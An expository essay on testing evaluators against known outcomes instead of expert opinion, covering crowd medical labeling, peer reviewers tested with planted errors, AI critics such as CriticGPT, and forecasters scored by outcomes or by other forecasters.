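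A similar contest from Vienna allows a cleaner comparison on cancers, and biopsies again confirmed every malignant label. Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, counted people as experts if they had more than ten years' experience with the magnifying instrument used to examine skin lesions, so most of the nonexperts were doctors, many of them dermatologists. Eight nonexperts voting together named the exact type of lesion about as often as one expert did (68.5% and 68.4%). The results for the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant were as follows.

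| | Malignant lesions caught | Benign lesions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| One nonexpert | 73.1% | 77.4% |
| Eight nonexperts | 76.9% | 80.1% |
| One expert | 74.0% | 85.8% |

The crowd caught slightly more cancers than the expert but also raised more false alarms. It was more willing to call a lesion malignant but no better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones. Biopsy results also exist only for lesions that a doctor chose to remove, so a cancer that looks harmless to every dermatologist could be labeled benign by consensus.

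Other DiagnosUs contests have used only expert labels. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, the answers came from 20 experts, who agreed so poorly on 31 features of moles that the researchers merged the features into six. In *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs*, one trained expert outlined the diseased skin and a dermatologist reviewed the outlines. Raters get the same kind of feedback in all these contests and can't tell from it whether an answer is based on a biopsy or an expert's opinion.

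### How the mix of cases teaches raters to miss

Raters can learn a shared error even from feedback that is always true, if the trainer chooses the wrong mix of cases. Suppose a rater looks for *blasts*, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia, and gets 30% of the blasts and 30% of the other cells wrong. The corrections the rater receives depend on how common blasts are among the cases.

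| | Missed blasts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cells, 50 of them blasts | 15 | 15 |
| 100 cells, 20 of them blasts | 6 | 24 |

In the second case, four out of five corrections are for suspected blasts that were harmless. The natural response is to say "blast" less often, which reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested how 25 novices and 21 medical professionals responded as blast cells became rarer. The correct answers came from three pathologists specialising in blood, who all agreed on only 547 of the 748 images. Everyone judged some cells with feedback and some without, and the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% in both conditions. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast" as blasts became rarer, but neither group changed significantly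 without it.

The novices kept leaning toward "not a blast" after the feedback stopped. Lyu and colleagues measured this bias with the *criterion*, which is 0 for a rater who leans neither way and positive for one who leans toward "not a blast". When novices judged an even mix of blasts and non-blasts without feedback, the criterion was 0.04 for those who had not yet had any feedback in the main experiment and 0.89 for those who had just finished the part with feedback. At the novices' level of skill, that difference corresponds to missing roughly 70% of blasts instead of 38%, and to a false alarm rate of about 11% instead of 35%.

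Feedback also made the professionals more cautious, including those who review more than 1,000 blood samples a year, though the effect was smaller. It changed how much evidence people in both groups wanted before saying "blast", but did not improve their ability to tell blasts from other cells.

The change makes sense if one cell in five is a blast in real work and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, because a cautious rater then makes fewer errors overall. But in medicine a miss is usually worse, and a training set may have a different mix of cells from real work.

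The clearest evidence on what a trainer can do about missed rare cases comes from an experiment on DiagnosUs. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) first reanalysed a laboratory study in which people knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts. On average, they missed 51.1% of the blasts. Taking a majority vote of seven labels raised the miss rate, because voting amplifies errors that most people make.

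The researchers then ran contests with 290 raters in which 20% of the unlabeled cells were blasts. Blasts made up 20% of the gold items for some raters and 50% for others. The unlabeled cells were the same in both conditions, and only the feedback differed. Pathologists' labels again served as the truth. When 20% of the gold items were blasts, raters who gave yes/no answers missed between 35% and 40% of the unlabeled blasts. Combining the votes of nine raters still missed 28%, and a neural network trained on those votes missed 24%. When 50% of the gold items were blasts, misses fell and false alarms rose, so the two kinds of error were much closer to balanced.

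Some raters gave a probability instead of a yes or no, which allowed a second remedy. Epping and colleagues compared the stated probabilities with the correct answers on gold items and fitted a curve to correct them:

log-odds after correction = α × log-odds before + β

A positive β raises every estimate and a negative one lowers it. The researchers corrected each rater's answers in this way, averaged them, and then corrected the averages. Before the last step, the averages were far too low. For example, about three-quarters of the cells with averages between roughly 29% and 43% were blasts. The second correction cut the crowd's miss rate from about 55% to 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%, even though only 20% of the gold items were blasts.

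A trainer can therefore remove a shared error after collecting the answers if the error pushes them all in the same direction and the gold items are good enough to measure it. The method can't correct errors specific to one unusual kind of cell, because a single curve adjusts all cells with the same average answer alike. It also can't correct errors the pathologists made when they labeled the gold items.

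### Trainees and the cases that experts miss

None of these studies trained one group on expert labels and a comparable group on outcomes, or reported separately how trainees did on cases that experts get wrong. Zotti and colleagues had at least 24 such cases but gave the students no feedback on any of them. Chen and colleagues used surgically confirmed fractures but compared students with radiologists only on overall accuracy. The studies show that some people can learn to read certain images quickly from true answers, but not that they would have learned anything different from a radiologist's answers.

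*Hip fracture or not* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023) used X-rays of hip fractures, collected in Taipei from patients who later had surgery. At the patient's first visit, emergency doctors had missed eight of the 11 fractures that the researchers classed as difficult. One fracture was so faint that only 13.6% of the doctors and medical students in the study detected it. Zhang and colleagues didn't train anyone, but a researcher could use such X-rays to teach one group of novices from the emergency department's first reading and another from the final diagnosis, then test both groups on fractures that the first reading missed.

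If the first readings are wrong on 5% of images, two groups that each see 1,100 images get different feedback on only 55 of them. That may be too few to teach anything, so the training set should contain more missed fractures than a normal caseload does. It should also include easier cases, because training only on hard ones worked badly in Melbourne. Emergency doctors are also a weaker standard than radiologists. A stricter test would include fractures that radiologists missed too, as long as the X-ray shows some sign of them that a trainee could learn.

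## Peer reviewers tested with errors planted in the papers

Flaws in a scientific paper may never come to light, so journals can rarely score their reviewers against what happened later. A journal can instead plant errors in a paper and see which reviewers notice them. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, did this in a large trial of reviewer training, and its editors also rated the same reviews. The trial therefore scored the same reviewers against both expert opinion and a known truth.

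### The BMJ trial

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a trial in which the *BMJ* randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both kinds of training covered what the journal's editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. The researchers took three published reports of trials about organising clinical work, removed the authors' names and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Reviewers received the first paper before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months later.

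Two editors rated each review from 1 to 5 on a standard eight-item form, which covers how well the reviewer discussed the paper's methods and how constructive and well supported the comments were. The team had decided in advance that a difference of 0.4 in this rating would matter to a journal. Two researchers who didn't know who had written each review counted the major errors it mentioned. On the first paper, reviewers scored an average of 2.71 for quality and found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors.

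| | No training | Self-taught | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper: editors' rating | 2.56 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Second paper: major errors found | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Second paper: recommended rejection | 76% | 92% | 84% |
| Third paper: major errors found | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

Training helped, but even the best group missed almost two-thirds of the major errors in the second paper, and no gain in the editors' ratings reached 0.4. About four in five trainees had expected their reviews to improve. The results may also overstate the benefit of the self-taught package. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some people who never used it also didn't return the second review, which would have left the more motivated reviewers in the comparison.

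By the third paper, the groups' quality ratings no longer differed significantly. Trained reviewers still found more errors, but the gap had shrunk by more than a third and was not significant after the researchers adjusted for baseline scores and multiple comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, gives averages of 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without. These figures evidently describe the third paper, because the average without training matches and so does the number of reviewers, 418. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review, gives 418 as the smallest number of reviewers for any of the three papers. Cochrane's 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.20 to 0.90 errors, so the effect had probably weakened but not disappeared, though Cochrane has low confidence in the evidence.

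A second analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports that in all three papers reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning that patients were not allocated to treatments truly at random. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

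Some reviewers may have noticed more than they wrote down. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, took part in an earlier *BMJ* test with eight planted errors and described it in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. Greenhalgh's review listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller critique on request, but the journal never asked for one. A count of errors would treat that review as missing most of them. But some reviewers stopping once they had found enough to reject the paper can't explain all the misses in the later trial, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did.

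### Whether the two yardsticks moved together

On the second paper, both kinds of training raised reviewers' scores for quality and for errors found, and the self-taught group did better on both. Dividing the gains by the spread among reviewers on the first paper (0.73 points for quality and 1.9 for errors found) makes them easier to compare. The standardised gain in quality for the third paper comes from Cochrane.

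| Gain over no training, in standard deviations | Editors' rating | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught, second paper | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Workshop, second paper | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Both trained groups, third paper | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The error count rose more than the editors' ratings each time, although the estimates are imprecise enough that this could be chance. Noise probably explains some of the difference, because a noisier score makes a real gain look smaller relative to the spread of scores. Two editors' ratings of the same review correlated at 0.65, while two researchers' error counts correlated at 0.91.

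Although the training taught reviewers what editors want, the editors' ratings did not rise the most, which suggests that reviewers learned something about appraising trials and not only how to please an editor. But the planted errors were also connected to the journal. Nick Black, who created the test papers, designed the study with three *BMJ* staff, two of whom also helped run the workshops. Trainees may have learned to look for the kinds of flaw this group had in mind. The error count included only planted errors, so it gave reviewers no credit for other sound objections.

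Training had its most lasting effect on recommendations. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of untrained reviewers. Schroter and colleagues regard rejection as correct because the altered papers were so poor. But the trial included no sound papers, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right every time, and the training may simply have made reviewers harsher.

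Planted errors can also expose a bias that editors might share with reviewers. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a trial report. The versions contained the same planted errors and differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers who read the version with no effect found more of the errors and gave the methods lower scores. An editor who also prefers positive results might have rated the lenient reviews as fair.

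Research on reviewer training still relies mostly on ratings. In Cochrane's review, only one trial provides evidence on finding errors. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (2026) evaluated a much longer course, of about 18 weeks, for doctoral students in Berlin. The study's main outcome was again the quality rating that *BMJ* editors gave the students' reviews.

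### How to score an evaluator with planted errors

The method works for any evaluator, human or AI, and for many kinds of material.

1. Choose items that are probably sound, such as published papers or working code.
2. Change some of them so that they are definitely wrong, and record what the error is and where it is.
3. Check that each change really is an error and that nothing superficial, such as an odd turn of phrase, gives it away.
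4. Mix the altered items with unaltered ones and count two things:

miss rate = planted errors not reported / all planted errors

false-alarm rate = sound items flagged / all sound items

A tester needs to measure both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, because an evaluator can avoid misses by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. If the evaluator gives each item a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, the *area under the curve* (AUC) combines the two rates. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

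False alarms are harder to count than misses. A published paper usually has some flaws of its own, and a tester who knows only about the planted errors can't tell a complaint about one of those flaws from a false alarm. The tester can pay experts to check every complaint, which makes the test depend on expert labels again, or limit how many complaints each evaluator may make.

The planted errors determine the right answer, whatever anyone thinks of the paper. Suppose a tester plants ten errors and most experts notice only four. An evaluator that copies the experts perfectly will also find four, while one that finds four more will score twice as high. The test can separate these two evaluators only because it includes errors that most experts miss. If the tester kept only errors that experts reliably recognise, copying the experts would be enough for full marks.

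### OpenAI's critic for computer code

OpenAI used planted errors to train an AI evaluator as well as to test it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote comments on code produced by ChatGPT. Contractors edited subtle bugs into the code and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

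The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. The reward still came from human judgment, but the people judging knew where a bug was and could see whether a critique had found it. Contractors agreed with each other more about critiques when they could refer to a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, both on planted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself.

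CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For bugs ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. The researchers could make it write longer critiques, in which it identified more real problems but reported more false ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone and caught a similar number of bugs.

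The critic also found problems that human raters had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another contractor re-rated the answer with the critique at hand, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave only 6% a similarly poor rating. Some of the difference may come from the critic flagging suspicious answers, or from contractors deferring to it.

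A harder test gave less encouraging results. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to competition programming problems, one that passed the problem's automatic tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code. An early critic's comments did not significantly help them. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, so a critic of about the same ability may have been unable to find the bugs. Still, skill at finding planted bugs did not carry over to this test, where the answer could be checked automatically.

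### Newer tests of AI reviewers

AI models now write many of the planted errors as well as look for them. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two models alter papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, producing 713 altered papers in which one of the main claims no longer held. The researchers counted only a model's top guesses about where the error was, so that a model couldn't score well by flagging everything. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, located 19% of the errors with three guesses and 39% with ten.

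Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, worked with Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too easy, so Litvak began deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. The best AI system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Pooling helps because it keeps errors that only one system noticed, which a majority vote would discard. But it also combines the systems' false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The best system made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were right.

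All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions, which left open the possibility that the researchers had reported only favourable results. No system mentioned this, so comparing the systems with each other could not have revealed that they had missed it.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used two measures, as the *BMJ* had. One was how often an AI reviewer made more comments on the weaker of two papers, as judged by citations, acceptance decisions and human review scores. The other was the share of planted errors it caught. OpenAIReview, in the table, is an open-source tool that has a model read a paper passage by passage.

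| AI reviewer | More comments on the weaker paper | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model, single prompt | 80% | 31.0% |
| The same model in OpenAIReview | 60% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | 83% | 71.6% |

GPT-5.5 led on both measures. But a trainer who chose between the two DeepSeek versions by how closely their judgments matched human opinion of the papers would have picked the one that caught far fewer errors. The figures in the first column are less certain than those in the second because they come from only 74 papers.

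In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons in view. The researchers had planted errors in the AI's verdicts by moving some of its scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the participants that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that anyone had tampered with it.

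The experts' AUC was 0.77, meaning a planted error received a lower agreement rating than a correct AI score about 77% of the time. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Errors made up about a quarter of the scores in this comparison. If only 50 of every 1,000 AI scores were wrong, experts with the same rates would catch 22 of them and wrongly challenge 95 correct ones.

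Dong and colleagues also found that experts seldom changed their own ratings after seeing a planted error. They concluded that noticing a bad score often doesn't lead to a revision. But an expert who had already given a sensible rating had no reason to revise it.

### Errors that nobody thinks to plant

If the people who plant the errors belong to the profession being tested, they may leave out the kinds of error that the profession tends to overlook, and an evaluator who overlooks them too will still do well. Greenhalgh's letter contains a similar complaint, that artificial studies of peer review "contain the ossified assumptions of the study designers".

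CriticGPT shows that this can affect training too. The version trained without an added search step improved more on planted bugs than on ChatGPT's own bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

Checks meant to make a test fair can further narrow the range of errors it covers. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an AI model proposed errors, such as a number in the abstract that contradicts a table, and the researchers checked that reviewers could detect them. Errors like these test whether an evaluator compares one part of a paper with another, which requires little knowledge of the field. Dong and colleagues dropped planted errors when expert consensus was unclear or when spotting them required knowledge from outside the video.

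One of their own videos placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI judge flagged it. The screening rules would have excluded a planted error that depended on the same fact, even though errors of this kind distinguish a good evaluator from one that copies experts.

Experts often know better but fail to notice an error. Planted errors test this well, because making an error is much easier than finding one. Litvak could delete a sentence in seconds, and no system detected the deletion. Planted errors are much less useful when experts hold a false belief. Meehl's psychologists, for example, gave too little weight to the neurotic scales. If they had been asked to plant a mistake in a colleague's assessment, they would have had no reason to choose that one, and might have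 planted the correct weighting as the error. A small preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress found a similar divide at the *BMJ*, whose review process dealt well with errors in how studies were done but showed much less awareness of errors in the "mental model" behind them.

Testers can use errors that occurred naturally and were discovered later, so that they don't have to invent their own. Xi and colleagues point out that notices for withdrawn papers often don't say exactly what was wrong, and that critics on public comment sites may have misunderstood the paper. One team checked such cases by hand and confirmed 91 errors in 83 papers. Such a collection also includes only errors that somebody noticed. The natural bugs in OpenAI's tests were ones that contractors had already caught, and they were easier to find and less severe than the planted ones. To cover a profession's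 blind spots, natural errors must have been exposed by something other than the profession's usual reading, such as a failed replication or a program that crashed.

Litvak considers correcting for this by giving more weight to the kinds of error that reviewers rarely catch. This fails for any kind that reviewers never catch, just as the similar correction for patients whom doctors rarely test fails for those they never test.

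An opponent who tries to get errors past the evaluator can also come up with errors that a tester would not think of. Unlike opponents who argue before a judge, this one only makes the test items. OpenAI's contractors played this role, and their bugs became noticeably subtler when they had to beat the critic. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to do the same. Such a model could try thousands of changes and keep those that the evaluator misses, including kinds that no person had considered.

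An opponent rewarded only for planting changes that the evaluator misses will tend to make harmless ones, because those are the easiest to get past a checker that looks for mistakes. So each change has to be confirmed as an error. In code, an automatic test can do this by showing that the altered program fails. In a psychology paper, an expert usually has to decide, and will reject a real error that experts don't recognise as one. Trained opponents are therefore most promising for tasks with checkable answers, where planted errors are less needed.

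For other tasks, testers could take the kinds of flaws that replications, biopsies or other outcomes have exposed, especially those that reviewers had let through, and plant them in new material. The testers would then know where every error is, and an AI evaluator could not have read the corrections during training. The test would still cover only blind spots that an outcome has already revealed.

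## Forecasters scored by what happened or by what other forecasters said

Anyone can check a forecast of a public event once its date has passed, so testing forecasters doesn't require planted errors. This has let forecasting tournaments select and reward lay people on a large scale by how accurate their forecasts proved. For questions that no event will settle soon, researchers have tried paying forecasters to predict what other good forecasters will say.

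### Why an honest forecast gets the best score

The usual penalty is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term of the second line, which is smallest when r = p. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. A rule that makes the honest report the best one is a *proper scoring rule*. Similar rules can lack this property. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so would do best by pretending to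 be certain.

Now suppose the penalty is the squared distance from m, the median forecast of a reference group. The forecaster doesn't know m in advance, so the expected penalty is

(r − expected m)² + variance of m

and the best report is the forecaster's guess of the group's median. The forecaster's own view of the event matters only as a clue to what the group will say. Take someone who thinks an event is 60% likely but expects the group to say 20%. Under outcome scoring, saying 20% adds 0.16 to this person's expected penalty. Under group scoring, saying 60% adds the same 0.16.

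Forecasters scored by what other forecasters said have a reason to depart from their honest estimates to match the group's error only if they can predict which way the group will err. But the people who can predict this are the ones whose honest forecasts would be most useful.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed this kind of scoring for questions that never resolve. Their main answer to the problem is to fill the reference group with people who have strong track records, so that nobody has much reason to expect a bias. They also worry that forecasters will ignore evidence they think others lack, such as an untranslated article, so they recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

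Adding more people helps when evidence is hard to find, but not when everyone finds it and misreads it. The paper's mathematical model excludes that case by assuming that each forecaster's information is right on average. If everyone's information were off in the same direction, they could all report it faithfully and score well while being wrong.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began four annual tournaments in which five university-based teams forecast world events. Each year had 100 to 150 questions that intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, won with thousands of volunteers. The volunteers did not forecast politics for a living, but about two-thirds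 had done graduate study.

*Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the win to training, teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, putting the best forecasters together, and better formulas for combining forecasts. The evidence on training is the strongest because the project assigned people to it at random. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the untrained group in all four years. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, revise their forecasts in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and average independent estimates.

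An improvement of 6% to 11% is larger than it sounds, because no forecaster can remove the p(1 − p) part of the score. Each tournament lasted about eight or nine months, so the benefit was more than a brief boost after the lesson. The four results don't show how long the benefit of one lesson lasts beyond that, because the project revised the training from year to year and returning forecasters stayed in the same group.

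They also don't show how much people learned from outcomes, because trained and untrained forecasters could both see their scores and ranks. Comparing the two groups measures only the effect of the teaching. The project used outcomes to find out which teaching worked and which people forecast well. A trainer would do much the same in light of the experiments with numerical cues, where people learned little from seeing results one at a time.

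*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams after the first year. They became known as *superforecasters*, and a proposal to find "superjudges" of expert-level answers borrows the idea. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as other forecasters could 60 days ahead. Some of that lead may come from working in strong teams rather than from individual skill.

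The popular claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information seems to come from a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the project with a prediction market run inside the intelligence community. The project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' market at 0.23. But Oliver points out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the project's score combined forecasts from a much wider pool than the superforecasters, and that the study covered 139 questions.

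The study also compares two ways of combining forecasts. The project combined its forecasts with a statistical formula tuned for that purpose, while the analysts traded in a market, so the formula could explain part of the gap. The study is good evidence that a well-run crowd of amateurs can beat a professional institution on the institution's own questions, but much weaker evidence that a typical superforecaster beats a typical analyst.

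### Scoring people against superforecasters

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021. They asked 1,284 people from an online panel to forecast ten quantities that anyone could look up at the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. For each quantity, people gave a central estimate and four other points to express their uncertainty.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three payment rules. In one group, five people chosen by lottery won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five people closest to the actual results. In the third, they went to the five closest to the answers of a panel of superforecasters. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and could win prizes for being close to the actual results.

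The table gives errors in standard deviations of the lottery group's errors, with that group's mean set to zero. Lower is better.

| Rewarded for | Central estimate: median | Central estimate: mean | All five points: median | All five points: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Closeness to results | −0.53 | −0.18 | −0.61 | −0.29 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.51 | −0.16 |
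| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.82 | −0.62 |

The researchers had chosen the median error for central estimates as their main measure in advance. On that measure, the two accuracy incentives did about equally well (p = 0.40), and both beat the lottery. When the researchers counted all five points, outcome scoring was ahead (p = 0.03). The means also favour outcome scoring. The reciprocal group improved about two-thirds as much as the outcome-scored group on central estimates, and a little over half as much on all five points. The two incentives therefore worked about equally well for the typical participant, but the experiment doesn't rule out a modest loss of accuracy from reciprocal scoring.

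The results were this close largely because the panelists were superforecasters. IARPA's tournaments had identified them by scoring their forecasts against outcomes, and in this experiment they were again much more accurate than everyone else. A participant trying to guess their answers would look up the oil price and think about where it might go, just as someone trying to guess the price itself would. Few participants could have had reason to expect the superforecasters to be wrong about the weather in a particular direction, so the two rules rewarded nearly the same answers.

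Participants also forecast only once and never learned from the panel's answers. The experiment tested the effect of an incentive to think hard, which either rule provides. It did not test what happens when evaluators receive hundreds of corrections from a group with a consistent bias. Testing that would require a panel with a known bias and participants who had some chance of noticing it.

In August 2020 the researchers had used the method on questions that nobody could settle. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent, and each person's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Karger and colleagues see this as a sign that the method gives stable results, but it could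 equally be because the two teams read the same sources and reasoned alike.

The forecasters also estimated total deaths without any new policy, which could be checked against the recorded deaths. The combined median from the two teams of proven forecasters was 280,000 for 2020. The actual figure was just under 379,000, near their 75th percentile. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September.

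Some forecasters had noticed that the bonus rewarded matching the other team. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They estimated the average difference at 15% and gave various reasons for it. The other 12 said they had always reported what they believed.

### What superforecasters and experts both missed

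The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a better test of whether a record of accurate forecasts protects a group from shared error. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, along with many shorter-term questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known at the time.

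Four of them were about AI. Three of these covered how well models would do on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY), and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which one did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
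|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the group selected on outcomes was further off. If forecasters were scored by squared distance from the outcome, where lower is better, one who had given the Olympiad result a 50% chance would get 0.25, and one who repeated the superforecasters' 2.3% would get 0.95. If they were scored by squared distance from the superforecasters' forecast instead, the one who repeated it would get a perfect 0, and the more accurate forecaster would get 0.23.

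How strongly this counts against the superforecasters depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same advances in AI drove all of them. If they were bound to happen together or not at all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, and the misses could plausibly be bad luck. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts regard all the misses since 2022 as one large correlated failure.

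The misses have continued, though. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2026, though top human and AI forecasters had given this only a 5% chance that summer. The article suggests that starting from historical frequencies and adjusting a little usually works best, but that in AI it may work less well than reasoning from a general theory, such as the steady gains from larger models.

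That would explain how people with excellent records could share this error. The superforecasters earned their name on political and economic questions that mostly resolved within a year, where expecting little change is a good habit. Even in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen. Scoring forecasters on such outcomes probably rewards expecting little change, a habit that fails when a field speeds up.

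Overall, the domain experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, but the experts were often further off on climate technology. They expected plants to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable power would cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Training people to match either group's forecasts would have taught them to underestimate progress in AI and overestimate progress in green technology.

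The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a large gain. But when nearly all the forecasts are too low, the median is too low as well.

### AI models trained on resolved questions

AI developers can train a forecaster directly on outcomes, because a model can work through thousands of resolved questions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a fairly small language model, with 14 billion parameters, to read a question and state a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score, so training made reasoning that led to good scores more likely. In one version, an answer without a usable probability received a reward of −0.25, the same as an answer of 50%.

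*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that this kind of training improves Brier scores by 5% to 10%, about as much as an hour's lesson does for people. It also warns that models trained for too long drift toward answers near 0% or 100%. This is surprising because a proper scoring rule should penalize false certainty. One likely reason is that a model that sees the same questions many times starts to memorize the answers, and extreme forecasts score best when the answer is known.

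*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another reason in how trainers process the score. GRPO, a common training method, has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the batch average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from that average by the spread of scores in the batch, which can remove the rule's incentive to forecast honestly.

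Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's answers are all close to 80%. Small differences between the answers change the score four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, because the squared penalty is steeper further from the result. These larger differences, which occur in one case out of five, should keep the model from overclaiming. Dividing by the spread shrinks them to the same size as the others. The training then pushes the model toward 94% instead of 80%, according to Ye and colleagues' formula. In their tests, leaving out the division gave better probabilities and hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right.

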